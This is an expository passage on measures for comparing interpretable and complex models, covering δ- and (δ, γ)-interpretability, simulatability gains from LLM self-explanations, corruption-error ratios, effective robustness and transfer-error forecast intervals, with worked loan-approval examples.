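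The upper limit comes from an algorithm that makes random cuts between the centres of a good clustering until each centre has its own leaf. Suppose a case lies at distance d from its own centre, and the other k − 1 centres all lie at a much greater distance D in separate directions. The first cut separates the case from its own centre with a probability of about d / ((k − 1)D). The case then ends up with a centre at distance D, so the first cut adds about d / (k − 1) to the case's expected distance from its assigned centre. The next cut adds about d / (k − 2), and so on up to d. Adding the original distance d gives an expected distance of d × (1 + H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1). Gupta and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of centres is worse for this algorithm.

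Squaring the distances increases the penalty for separating a point from its centre, and for some data sets any single cut raises the k-means cost by a factor proportional to k. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) credits this lower bound to Gamlath and colleagues. Apart from unspecified constants, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of ln ln k, which is about 1.5 for a hundred groups. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the true factor matches the lower bound.

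The price may be much lower on real data than in the worst case. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) shows that the k-medians price is close to 1, even with many groups, when the groups are well separated and have few extreme cases. But the price can be hard to calculate for a particular data set. Gupta and colleagues proved that, under a standard conjecture, no efficient algorithm can always find a threshold tree whose cost is within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best tree's cost.

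A looser definition of readability lowers the price of explainability. Trees with more than k leaves have better worst-case bounds. According to *SpEx*, some richer kinds of tree can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, so their price is 1, but they are arguably harder to understand.

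## Measuring how much an explanation improves a simple model

A bank that finds its decision tree too inaccurate can try to improve the tree before giving it up, for instance by using information from XGBoost. *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring the result with δ-interpretability, the ratio of the error after such help to the error before. Dhurandhar and colleagues revised the measure a year later in the paper that contains the home-loan results.

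### The definition

The target model M is the simple model, or the person, that receives the information. It belongs to a class H, such as all decision trees up to a given depth. A procedure is any way of giving M information, and M′ is the model that results. Let e(M) be M's expected error on a chosen population of cases. The procedure is δ-interpretable if M′ also belongs to H and

e(M′) ≤ δ · e(M)

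Because this is an inequality, a procedure that is 0.8-interpretable is also 0.9-interpretable. Researchers therefore report the smallest value that holds, which is e(M′) / e(M). The information improved the target model if this value is below 1 and made it worse if the value is above 1. The population can be all loan applicants, or only people similar to one applicant if the aim is to test an explanation of a single decision.

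The information can come from anywhere, so even extra training data would count as an explanation if it lowered the tree's error. A narrower definition rules this out by requiring the procedure to derive its information from a complex model, but keeps the same inequality. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that neither definition uses the complex model's own error, so a tree whose error falls from 40% to 20% has a δ of 0.5 even if the complex model's error is 2%.

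The rule that M′ must stay in H prevents a procedure from improving a tree by making it larger. It also limits what information is useful. Information can improve a linear formula by changing its coefficients or inputs, but the formula cannot express that debt is risky only for people with low incomes. The 2017 paper adds that the target model need not be readable. A second ratio, γ, measures performance on altered data.

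### Turning confidence into weights

Dhurandhar and colleagues also propose their own procedure. The bank could train XGBoost and record the probability it assigns to the actual outcome of each past application. It would then retrain the tree, weighting each application in proportion to that probability. Suppose two applicants both repaid, and XGBoost had given repayment a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. In the retraining, a mistake on the first applicant counts three times as much as a mistake on the second.

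If an accurate complex model assigns a low probability to an observed outcome, the outcome was probably due to chance or to a pattern too intricate for a small tree. The tree has only a few splits, so it performs better when it uses them on cases it can get right. Boosting instead concentrates on the cases that earlier models got wrong. Dhurandhar (2018), in *Interpretability and performance*, explains that boosting uses hard cases to make a series of models differ from each other, whereas a single model of fixed size is unlikely to learn cases that the complex model gets wrong.

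A variant of the procedure has an exact justification, provided that XGBoost's probabilities are correct. Suppose XGBoost gives its preferred answer for an applicant a probability of p. A tree that gives the same answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a tree that gives the other answer is wrong with probability p. Disagreeing with XGBoost therefore adds 2p − 1 to the expected error:

tree's expected error = average of (1 − p) + average of (2p − 1) × D

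Here D is 1 for applicants on whom the tree and XGBoost disagree, and 0 for the rest. The tree cannot affect the first average. To reduce the second average, the bank should train the tree to match XGBoost's answers and weight each applicant by 2p − 1. An applicant with p = 0.95 then has a weight of 0.90, nine times the weight of an applicant with p = 0.55. If XGBoost is overconfident, the weights will also be wrong.

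### How much the weights helped

The procedure worked best on data from a study in which about 50 people rated the smell of hundreds of molecules. The task was to predict from a molecule's chemical properties whether people would find its odour pleasant. The target model was the lasso, a linear method that drops most inputs, and the complex model was a random forest. Weighting by the forest's confidence in the recorded label lowered the lasso's error from 0.32 to 0.26, close to the forest's error of 0.24. The variant based on the forest's predicted label lowered it to 0.27.

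The table compares this result with others from the same paper. The last column gives the reduction in the target model's error as a share of the original gap between the two models.

| Target model and task | Error before | Error after | Complex model's error | δ | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, odours | 32% | 26% | 24% | 0.81 | 75% |
| Small neural network, photographs | 26.9% | 23.7% | 15.5% | 0.88 | 27% |
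| Decision tree, chip manufacturing | 25.7% | 22.9% | 8.8% | 0.89 | 17% |
| Linear model, artificial data | 23.4% | 21.8% | 14.4% | 0.93 | 18% |
| Naive Bayes, home loans | 33.1% | 32.2% | 26.6% | 0.97 | 14% |
| Decision tree, home loans | 28.9% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 0.98 | 22% |

Although the manufacturing tree closed a smaller share of the gap than the home-loan tree, it has a much better δ because it had more room to improve. Even if the home-loan tree had matched XGBoost, its δ would have been 0.92. A bank comparing procedures across different tasks therefore needs the complex model's error as well as δ.

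The home-loan tree's gain of half a percentage point, or about 15 of the roughly 3,000 test applications, is also small enough to be due to chance. By the formula for paired comparisons, it would be distinguishable from zero only if the two trees classified fewer than about 2% of the applications differently. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate that weighting closed about a quarter of the gap on these data. That is right for the tree on both accuracy and AUC, but for naive Bayes, weighting closed only 14% of the gap on accuracy and 5% on AUC.

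They compared weighting with distillation on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a complex model assigns to each possible answer. The complex model was a neural network with 84.5% accuracy, and the target models were four smaller networks.

| Approximate size relative to complex network | Plain accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Distilled accuracy | δ, weighted | δ, distilled |
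|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 73.2% | 76.3% | 65.8% | 0.88 | 1.27 |
| 1/3 | 75.8% | 78.5% | 70.1% | 0.89 | 1.23 |
| 1/2 | 78.8% | 81.5% | 73.4% | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 79.9% | 82.1% | 77.3% | 0.89 | 1.13 |

Distillation made every network worse, which suggests a problem with the set-up rather than the method. The distilled networks learned only from the complex network's probabilities, without the true labels. The temperature, which controls how extreme these probabilities are, was 0.5. Distillation normally uses values above 1, because the small probabilities given to wrong answers contain much of the useful information. Across eight temperatures, the accuracy of the largest of the four networks varied between 68% and 77% with no clear pattern. On the manufacturing data, distillation did help, with a δ of 0.95 against 0.89 for weighting.

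The photograph results also call for caution because the complex network learned from 30,000 images and the smaller networks were trained on a different 20,000. The weights may have passed on information from images that the small networks never saw. Someone with all 50,000 images could train a small network on the whole set, so weighting should be compared with that.

### When a better teacher helps less

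A more accurate complex model does not always give a better δ. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained five neural networks of different sizes to recognise handwritten digits, and used each to weight examples for a simple network with about 8,000 parameters. The largest, with about 1.2 million parameters, was the most accurate but gave a δ of 0.98. The second smallest, with about 50,000 parameters, gave the best (lowest) δ, 0.95.

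The largest network's confidence was close to 1 on nearly 98% of the examples, so almost all of them received the same weight and the retraining hardly differed from plain training. The smaller network's confidence varied more, which gave the target model some information about which digits were hard. In this case δ depended on how the researchers extracted information from the network, so a δ of 0.98 does not mean that the large network contained little useful information.

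A follow-up method, ProfWeight, gets that information from the network's hidden layers, which may separate easy examples from hard ones even when the final layer gives every example high confidence. According to Dhurandhar's account, it attaches a small classifier, called a probe, to each hidden layer to predict the label from that layer's output. Easy examples should get high confidence from the early probes, and hard ones only from later probes, if at all. ProfWeight keeps the probes that are more accurate than the simple model by a chosen margin, averages their confidence in the true label, and uses the average as the example's weight.

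A second version searches directly for the weights that minimise the retrained model's loss. It must keep the average weight at 1, since the search could otherwise reduce the loss to zero by setting every weight to zero. Dhurandhar reports improvements of 3–4% for small networks on CIFAR-10 and about 13% for a decision tree on manufacturing data. *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (2018), which introduced ProfWeight, found that on both data sets the method outperformed plain training, distillation and weighting by the final layer's confidence alone.

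### The choice of starting point

To show that δ can describe many kinds of explanation, Dhurandhar and colleagues calculated it for 13 procedures, using their own experiments and those of other researchers. The table shows some of these values, recalculated from the errors and accuracies in the paper.

| Procedure | Starting point | Error before | Error after | δ as listed | δ recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
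| K-medoids | Random example digits | 25.9% | 20.8% | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ProtoDash | Random example digits | 25.9% | 14.8% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| P-Lasso | Random example digits | 25.9% | 29.9% | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| LIME | Random choice of words | 82.6% | 7.9% | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Decision sets | Guessing | 50% | 3% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Decision lists | Guessing | 50% | 18% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Adding 19 diagnoses | Formula with 32 diagnosis groups | 103.64% | 95.83% | 0.925 | 0.925 |

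The first three procedures choose 200 example digits, and a simple classifier gives each new digit the label of the nearest example. The δ of 0.73 listed for K-medoids would require an accuracy of about 81.1%, but the listed accuracy is 79.2%. The value for MMD-critic, another way of choosing the examples, changed from 0.24 in the 2017 paper to 0.92 in the revision, although both papers describe the same number of examples and the same training and test set sizes. The revised value agrees with the printed accuracies.

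The lowest values of δ come from the weakest starting points. LIME, which explains a single prediction with a small linear model, was tested on finding the words that mattered in book reviews. It missed 7.9% of them, while choosing words at random, which nobody would do in practice, missed 82.6%. This gives a δ of 0.10. If the starting point had missed only 20%, δ would have been 0.40. ProtoDash's δ would likewise rise from 0.57 to 0.71 if the classifier had started from the examples chosen by K-medoids.

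Decision sets and decision lists are two formats for if-then rules. In the study behind the rows for these formats, 47 students used such rules to answer ten true-or-false questions about diseases. The 50% error before the explanation is the rate expected from random guessing, not one measured on students without the rules. If students can partly guess which symptoms go with which disease, both values of δ are too low. With decision lists as the baseline instead of random guessing, the δ for decision sets is 0.17 instead of 0.06. An omitted row, for a method that extracts a decision tree from a random forest, has "human" as its target model, but its δ of 0.4 comes from how often two trees agreed with the forest.

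The medical-cost row tests the fixed-class rule. The target model was a linear formula that predicted people's health spending from demographic data and 32 broad diagnosis groups. The complex model used 264 narrower groups. The procedure added 19 of these to the formula, which lowered its average error from 103.64% of mean spending to 95.83%, below the complex model's 96.52%.

But a formula with 51 diagnosis variables does not belong to the class of formulas with 32. Dhurandhar and colleagues reply that the class should be whatever experts consider interpretable, and that 19 more variables are still manageable, while hundreds would not be. Whether the procedure satisfies the rule then depends on a judgement about its result. If they had defined the class in advance as all linear formulas with up to 60 variables, the procedure would have satisfied the rule, but its improvement should then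 have been measured from the best such formula an analyst could find without the procedure.

### The observer argument

Dhurandhar and colleagues defend using performance as the measure with a thought experiment. An observer wants to know whether a target model has understood some information but cannot communicate with it. The observer can then detect the transfer of information only as a change in the target model's performance. They compare the observer to a parent who judges a teacher by how a child performs before and after a lesson. They also argue that even someone checking their own understanding of a concept has to test themselves on a relevant task.

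Experiments with people support part of this argument, because people's own reports can be badly wrong. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a δ of 0.95. Relying on the participants' confidence would have greatly overestimated what they had learned. The accuracy gain is only 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and may be due to chance.

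The claim that performance is the only evidence is too strong. It assumes that the observer cannot look inside the target model, but anyone can read a short decision tree before and after retraining and see which branches changed. Unchanged performance also doesn't prove that the explanation conveyed no information. A loan officer might learn from an explanation why XGBoost rejects certain applicants and still make the same decisions. In the smell study, chemistry experts learned that the lasso's main inputs described a molecule's shape and charge, and this led to further research. The δ of 0.81 measures only the lasso's error, so it would have been the same if no expert had seen the model.

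Better performance can also have other causes. In another of the paper's examples, an engineer at a chip factory studied a list of at most four rules, found a problem with some gas flows, and fixed it. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, a δ of 0.95. The rules may well have caused the increase, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes at the factory. A comparison group helps account for other causes. In *Beyond Scores* (2026), trainee teachers who received explanations from an assessment tool reduced their errors more than trainees who received decision support without explanations. The second group's reduction roughly indicates how much of the first group's improvement came from practice and the tool's other output.

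### Students that learn to imitate a teacher

A comparison group cannot show whether the recipient learned from an explanation or just found the answer in it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by withholding explanations during the test. A student, usually a language model, learns to predict a teacher's outputs from examples, some with explanations, and is then tested on new cases without them. The score is the share of new cases on which the student and teacher agree, so it measures fidelity to the teacher rather than whether the predictions are correct.

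The student doesn't see explanations during the test, because an explanation method could then reveal the answer by highlighting the first word of a text for "no" and the second for "yes". An explanation could also consist of all the teacher's internal weights, which would let a student of the same design copy the teacher perfectly. To prevent this, Pruthi and colleagues allow only explanations that people can follow, such as highlighted words, and use students built differently from the teacher.

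In one experiment, the teachers were people who had labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that supported their judgement. The student was trained either to give more weight to the highlighted words (attention training) or to predict both the label and the highlighted passages (joint training).

| Training reviews | Accuracy without explanations | Attention training | δ | Joint training | δ |
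|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 81.5% | 0.76 | 75.2% | 1.01 |
| 900 | 79.0% | 83.1% | 0.80 | 80.0% | 0.95 |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 84.0% | 0.85 | 82.5% | 0.93 |

At 600 reviews, the same explanations therefore look very useful or useless, depending on how the student learns from them. With attention training, a student given 600 explained reviews did about as well as one given 1,200 unexplained reviews. This comparison expresses the explanations' value more concretely than δ does.

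Pruthi and colleagues then compared seven automatic methods for highlighting the words behind a model's decision. Methods based on the model's attention and on integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each word, helped students most. LIME was among the least helpful, despite its δ of 0.10 in the earlier table. The tasks differ, but the contrast shows that a δ measured against random words is a poor guide to how LIME compares with other serious methods.

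### Explanations written by language models

Recent studies apply similar tests to the explanations that language models give for their own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, then acted as predictors and had to guess what the tested model would answer about a similar patient who differed in at most two details. They guessed once without and once with the model's explanation of its original answer. If A₀ and A₁ are their accuracies without and with the explanation, the normalised simulatability gain is

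(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀) = 1 − (1 − A₁) / (1 − A₀) = 1 − δ

The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so δ ranged from 0.89 to about 0.63. For Gemma 3 4B, the model with the largest gain, the predictors' accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. These gains are averages that include some failures. On moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, the explanations of Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%, a δ of 1.30. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

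Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. This happened in between 5.8% and 15.1% of cases for each of the ten models for which they list the figure. The count includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation. Some errors are also unavoidable, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of only 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%.

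How much an explanation helps depends on who receives it. Averaged over the 18 models, explanations raised the accuracy of the predictor Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9%, a δ of 0.66. For Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a δ of 0.77. Newer and stronger predictors might therefore gain even less from the same explanations. Hong and Roth found the same pattern when they replaced their human participants with two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. These models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. Both gains are far above the two points for people. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched human predictions only about 60% of the time, so researchers still need human participants to find out whether explanations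 help people.

The studies also disagree about how much of the gain comes from learning how the model decides. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the Qwen 3 models, the gain fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%, and across five families the replacements kept 88% to 95% of the gain. Mayne and colleagues take the rest as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own reasoning that other models lack, but most of the gain did not require such knowledge. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often the model would change its answer, and explanations roughly halved this error for most predictors. A plausible argument for the original answer could have much the same effect even if another model wrote it.

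Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more basic problem when language models had to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. The classifier was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half, so a predictor that always gave the correct profession would score 50%. On several data sets, predictors scored above 70% without examples or explanations, which means they shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed the scores little. For one set of professions, predictors scored exactly the same with a method that described "dentist" using words about teeth as with one that used words about professors and scholarship.

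Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 0" stops predictors from solving the task directly, but it also lets explanations score well by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that deliberately revealed only which profession each label stood for, and it beat every real method. They withheld explanations during the test itself, the safeguard used by Pruthi and colleagues, but this failed because the predictors could still use the label meanings learned from the examples.

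Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation in every test with hidden names, overrepresenting the classifier's mistakes in the test, and choosing tasks that predictors cannot already solve easily. In their experiments, which used fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning, explanations helped most clearly when the classes were easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

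## Adding shifted data to the measure

A decision tree that performs nearly as well as XGBoost on this year's loan applicants may fall further behind on next year's, or it may catch up. To find out, a bank can test both models on data shifted from the training data in the way it expects its applicants to change. Some formulas for summarising the results compare the models' scores on the shifted data. Others compare how much each model's performance falls under the shift, and these can favour a different model.

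### Scores and drops

The simplest approach is to recalculate an ordinary ratio on the shifted data without retraining either model. If an asterisk marks a score on shifted data, retained performance becomes S\*/C\*, the error ratio becomes s\*/c\*, and retention above the baseline becomes (S\* − B\*) / (C\* − B\*). The table applies these formulas to the home-loan models. The accuracies for next year are invented, based on the assumption that the more common outcome rises from 52% to 60% of cases.

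| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost's accuracy | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| Decision tree's accuracy | 71.1% | 67.1% |
| Accuracy of always giving the most common answer | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Retained performance | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Error ratio | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Retention above the baseline | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The tree is closer to XGBoost on the shifted data, as measured by retained performance or the error ratio, but it captures a smaller share of XGBoost's advantage over the baseline. The gap between the two models shrank from 2.3 to 1.3 points, while XGBoost's lead over the baseline shrank proportionally more, from 21.4 to 8.4 points. The bank therefore also has to recalculate the baseline on the shifted data.

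The other approach compares the models' losses:

ratio of drops = (S − S\*) / (C − C\*) = (s\* − s) / (c\* − c)

The tree lost 4.0 points and XGBoost 5.0, so the ratio is 0.8. It has the same value for accuracy and error, because a drop in accuracy is an equal rise in error. A ratio below 1 means that the simple model lost less, but not that it now predicts better:

gap on shifted data = gap on ordinary data − (reference model's drop − simple model's drop)

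Here the gap is 2.3 − (5.0 − 4.0) = 1.3 points. The tree would outperform XGBoost only if XGBoost dropped over 2.3 points more than the tree did.

Ratios of drops are also less certain than ratios of scores, because each drop combines the sampling errors of two test sets. If both sets contain 3,000 applications, and one model is right and the other wrong on 12% of the cases in each, the one-point difference between the drops has a 95% margin of error of about 1.75 points. The data would then be consistent with equal drops, or even with a slightly larger drop for the tree.

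### Robustness in (δ, γ)-interpretability

δ-interpretability compares a simple model's error before and after the model receives help. Dhurandhar and colleagues extend it with a ratio of drops because they think a useful model should also work on inputs slightly different from those in the test. They give the example of people who manipulate their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits.

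A (δ, γ)-interpretable procedure must still meet the condition on δ, e(M′) ≤ δ · e(M), where M is the target model before the help and M′ the model afterwards. With e\* for the error on altered data, it must also meet a second condition:

e\*(M′) − e(M′) ≤ γ · (e\*(M) − e(M))

This limits how much the improved model's error may rise on the altered data, relative to the original model's rise. If the original model's error does rise, dividing by that rise gives the smallest γ that meets the condition:

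γ = (e\*(M′) − e(M′)) / (e\*(M) − e(M))

Like δ, this ratio leaves out the complex model's error. A γ of 0.8 means the help reduced the rise in the simple model's error by a fifth. The 0.8 for the home-loan tree, by contrast, is a measure of the tree's performance relative to XGBoost's.

Dhurandhar and colleagues describe three sources of altered data. An adversarial attack makes changes to test cases that a person would hardly notice but that are designed to make the model fail. A domain shift replaces the test cases with cases from the setting where people will use the model. Random noise disturbs the inputs or flips some labels. The altered examples in all three cases should be at least moderately likely to occur in the intended use, since failures on impossible inputs matter little.

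### The published example

To illustrate γ, Dhurandhar and colleagues generated 1,000 points in two classes separated by a curve that a straight-line classifier could not match exactly. They reweighted the points using the confidence of a k-nearest-neighbours model, then retrained the straight-line classifier. For the robustness test, they flipped 10% of the labels.

| | Error, original labels | Error, flipped labels | Rise |
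|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.234 | 0.290 | 0.056 |
| Improved model | 0.218 | 0.278 | 0.060 |

The result is γ = 0.060 / 0.056, or 1.07. By this measure the reweighting made the model less robust, even though it now makes fewer mistakes on both sets of labels.

This happens whenever researchers flip labels at random. The earlier formula for noisy outcomes implies that flipping a share q of the labels raises a model's error e by q(1 − 2e) on average, which is more for a model with a lower error. For the two models above, the expected γ is

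(1 − 2 × 0.218) / (1 − 2 × 0.234) = 0.564 / 0.532 = 1.06

The share of flipped labels cancels out, so flipping more or fewer of them would not help. For any procedure that improves a model with an error below 50%, this test gives an expected γ above 1. A perfect model's error would rise the most, since every flipped label would turn a correct answer into a mistake. The test measures how often the models were right on the original labels, not how they respond to unusual inputs.

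### When γ misleads

The ratio is undefined if the original model performs equally well on the altered data and the test data, because the denominator is then zero. Dhurandhar and colleagues write γ = 0 when a study had no robustness test, on the grounds that the altered data are then identical to the test data. Both rises are then zero, so any γ satisfies the condition. Seven of the 13 procedures they compare have this value, including LIME and the rule lists that helped the chip engineer. A reader could easily mistake the 0 for perfect robustness rather than a missing measurement.

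The ratio is also hard to interpret if either model does better on the altered data than on the ordinary data, as these invented cases show.

| Original model's rise | Improved model's rise | Ratio | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.2 | Only the original model got worse |
| −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.2 | Only the improved model got worse |
| −0.02 | −0.04 | 2.0 | Both got better, the improved model more so |
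| 0 | 0.01 | Undefined | Only the improved model got worse |

The same ratio of −0.2 describes both the best and the worst outcome for the improved model. When the original model's rise is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the ratio is the largest γ that meets the condition instead of the smallest. An ordinary domain shift can easily make the original model's rise negative, because next year's applicants may be easier to predict.

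A poor model can also get a good γ. A model that guesses at random has an error of about 50% on any two-class data, so its error doesn't rise when the data shifts, and its γ is 0. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested five methods of choosing example digits on a representative test set and on ten skewed sets, each with only one digit. One method, P-Lasso, is a milder case. Its examples were worse than random ones on the representative set (δ = 1.15), but its γ of 0.98 is slightly better than neutral. Across the five methods, δ ranges from 0.57 to 1.15 but γ only from 0.96 to 0.98, so the robustness test hardly distinguished good examples from bad ones.

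The comparison also includes defensive distillation, which distills one neural network into another of the same size so that the new one is harder to fool. On handwritten digits, the distilled network made 27% more mistakes than the original (δ = 1.27), but its error rose only 80% as much under attack (γ = 0.8). This may be worthwhile, since state-of-the-art networks make so few mistakes on ordinary digits that 27% more would still be few. But the two ratios alone aren't enough to tell, because they don't include either network's actual error.

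### Why γ vanishes without a shift

Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that (δ, γ)-interpretability reduces to δ-interpretability when the ordinary and altered data come from the same distribution. Each model then has the same expected error on both, so its expected rise in error is zero. The robustness condition becomes 0 ≤ γ × 0, which is always true, so only the condition on δ remains.

They think researchers would ideally test a model on every realistic case, such as a collection of several hundred million images with all their meaningful variations. A low error would then be enough to show that the model was robust. Researchers need a separate test for robustness only because real test sets are incomplete.

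The proof concerns expected errors, but errors measured on real samples also vary by chance. If a model's error is about 29%, the difference between its errors on two random samples of 3,000 loan applications from the same year has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Dividing one such chance difference by another could give almost any value of γ, even without a shift.

### Relative corruption error

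Image researchers were already using a ratio of the same form. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Some corruptions make recognition much harder than others, so the benchmark divides each network's error by that of AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012:

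corruption error = network's error on corrupted images / AlexNet's error on corrupted images

The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

relative corruption error = (network's corrupted error − its clean error) / (AlexNet's corrupted error − its clean error)

Both formulas use the average error over the five severities, and researchers then average the results over the 15 corruptions. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) explains that the relative version is meant to separate real gains in robustness from a general improvement on clean images.

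A worked example shows how differently the two versions can rate a network. AlexNet has a clean error of 43.5%, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists its error for each corruption. The newer network in the table is hypothetical and has a clean error of 24%.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error | Newer network's error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
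| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70% | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Changed brightness | 56.5% | 34% | 0.60 | 0.77 |

On noisy images, the newer network makes a fifth fewer mistakes than AlexNet, but its relative corruption error is above 1 because its clean error is much lower. The same effect may explain part of a result in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), where robustness appeared to decline from AlexNet to the later ResNet when measured by relative corruption error.

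The average over corruptions also weights mistakes unequally. AlexNet's error rose by 45.1 points on noisy images and by 13.0 on images with changed brightness. One extra point of error therefore adds 0.022 to a network's relative score for noise and 0.077 to its score for brightness, more than three times as much.

Researchers were still using the measure in 2023, sometimes with a baseline other than AlexNet. *DFM-X* (2023) uses a baseline model of the researchers' choice. If that model is the simple model before it receives help, the relative corruption error for a single corruption equals γ. An ordinary corruption error below 1 means that a network makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images than the baseline, but a relative corruption error below 1 doesn't, because a network that is poor on clean images has less accuracy to lose. *DFM-X* nonetheless interprets values below 1 on both versions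 as a sign that a network is more robust and makes fewer errors than the baseline. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) likewise treats a lower relative value as greater robustness.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, a later proposal for image classifiers, allows for this difference in starting points. Researchers test many models on ordinary and shifted data and fit a curve that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below the curve:

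effective robustness = S\* − β(S)

Here β(S) is the shifted accuracy that the curve predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy S. Suppose the bank has tested many other models, and those as accurate as the tree this year typically reach 66.3% next year, while those as accurate as XGBoost typically reach 68.8%. In our invented figures, the tree reaches 67.1% next year, so its effective robustness is 67.1 − 66.3, or 0.8 points. XGBoost reaches 68.4%, so its effective robustness is 68.4 − 68.8, or −0.4 points.

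Random guessing no longer looks perfectly robust, provided the curve predicts about 50% accuracy on shifted data for a model with 50% on ordinary data. But the result depends on which other models the researchers used to fit the curve, and a curve fitted to only a few would be unreliable. The measure also assumes that the ordinary data match every model's training data equally well. A foundation model trained on thousands of tables may have learned from data that resemble the shifted set, which would put it above the curve. The bank would still make fewer mistakes next year with XGBoost, even though XGBoost has lower effective robustness.

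### Transfer error and its normalised forms

A drop in accuracy can mean that a model is out of date, or that the new cases are harder for any model to predict. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) separate these causes by comparing a transferred model with models trained on the new data. They call each source of data a domain. In their application, a domain is a group of people who put a value on lotteries, but it could be a country or one of a bank's regions.

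The transfer error is the error on a target domain of a model trained on one or more other domains. It has two normalised forms:

transfer deterioration = transfer error / error of the same method when trained on the target domain

transfer shortfall = transfer error / lowest error of any method in a fixed set when trained on the target domain

Suppose a tree trained on applications from the north misclassifies 35% of those from the south. A tree trained on the southern applications misclassifies 28% of them, and the best of several methods trained there misclassifies 25%. The transfer deterioration is 35/28, or 1.25, which indicates how much the bank could gain by retraining the tree. The transfer shortfall is 35/25, or 1.40, which also includes what the bank loses by using a tree instead of the best method. Shortfall is therefore related to completeness, but it has no baseline, and its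 reference model can be trained on data that wasn't used to train the transferred model.

Both denominators use errors on the cases the method was trained on. This matters little for the lotteries, because many people valued the same ones and even a very flexible method can do no better than predict the average answer for each. But a deep random forest could almost memorise individual loan applications, so its error on them would be close to zero and its deterioration would look very large. For such data, a researcher should calculate the denominators by cross-validation within the target domain.

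Andrews and colleagues also compare two models directly by dividing one model's transfer error by the other's for the same training and target domains. When the simple model's error is the numerator, this is the error ratio on shifted data.

### A forecast interval from repeated splits

One transfer from north to south is weak evidence about what would happen in a different region, so Andrews and colleagues use 44 domains. They train each model on one domain at a time and test it on each of the other 43, which gives 44 × 43, or 1,892, transfer errors. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors are the limits of a forecast interval for a new domain.

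The interval contains 90% of the observed transfer errors, but its guaranteed coverage for a new domain is lower. Adding the new domain gives 45 × 44, or 1,980, possible pairs of training and target domains. If the new domain is no different in kind from the others, the transfer of interest is equally likely to be any of these pairs. The known pairs make up 1,892 of the 1,980, or 43/45. In the worst case, every pair that involves the new domain lies outside the interval, so the guaranteed coverage is 0.90 × 43/45, or 86%.

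With n known domains, r of them used for training each time, and τ as the upper percentile written as a fraction, the general formula is

guaranteed coverage = (2τ − 1) × (n − r) / (n + 1)

A bank with data from only five regions that trains on one at a time can guarantee coverage of 0.90 × 4/6, or 60%. Using the smallest and largest observed errors as limits would raise this only to 67%. More applications from the same five regions wouldn't help, because the guarantee depends on the number of domains. The interval also doesn't shrink to a point as domains are added, because the regions themselves differ. The same method works for the normalised forms and for the ratio of two models' errors. That ratio is more informative than separate intervals for each model, which can overlap even if one model almost always transfers better. Andrews and colleagues used these intervals to compare economic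 models with black boxes, and found that the economic models transferred more reliably.

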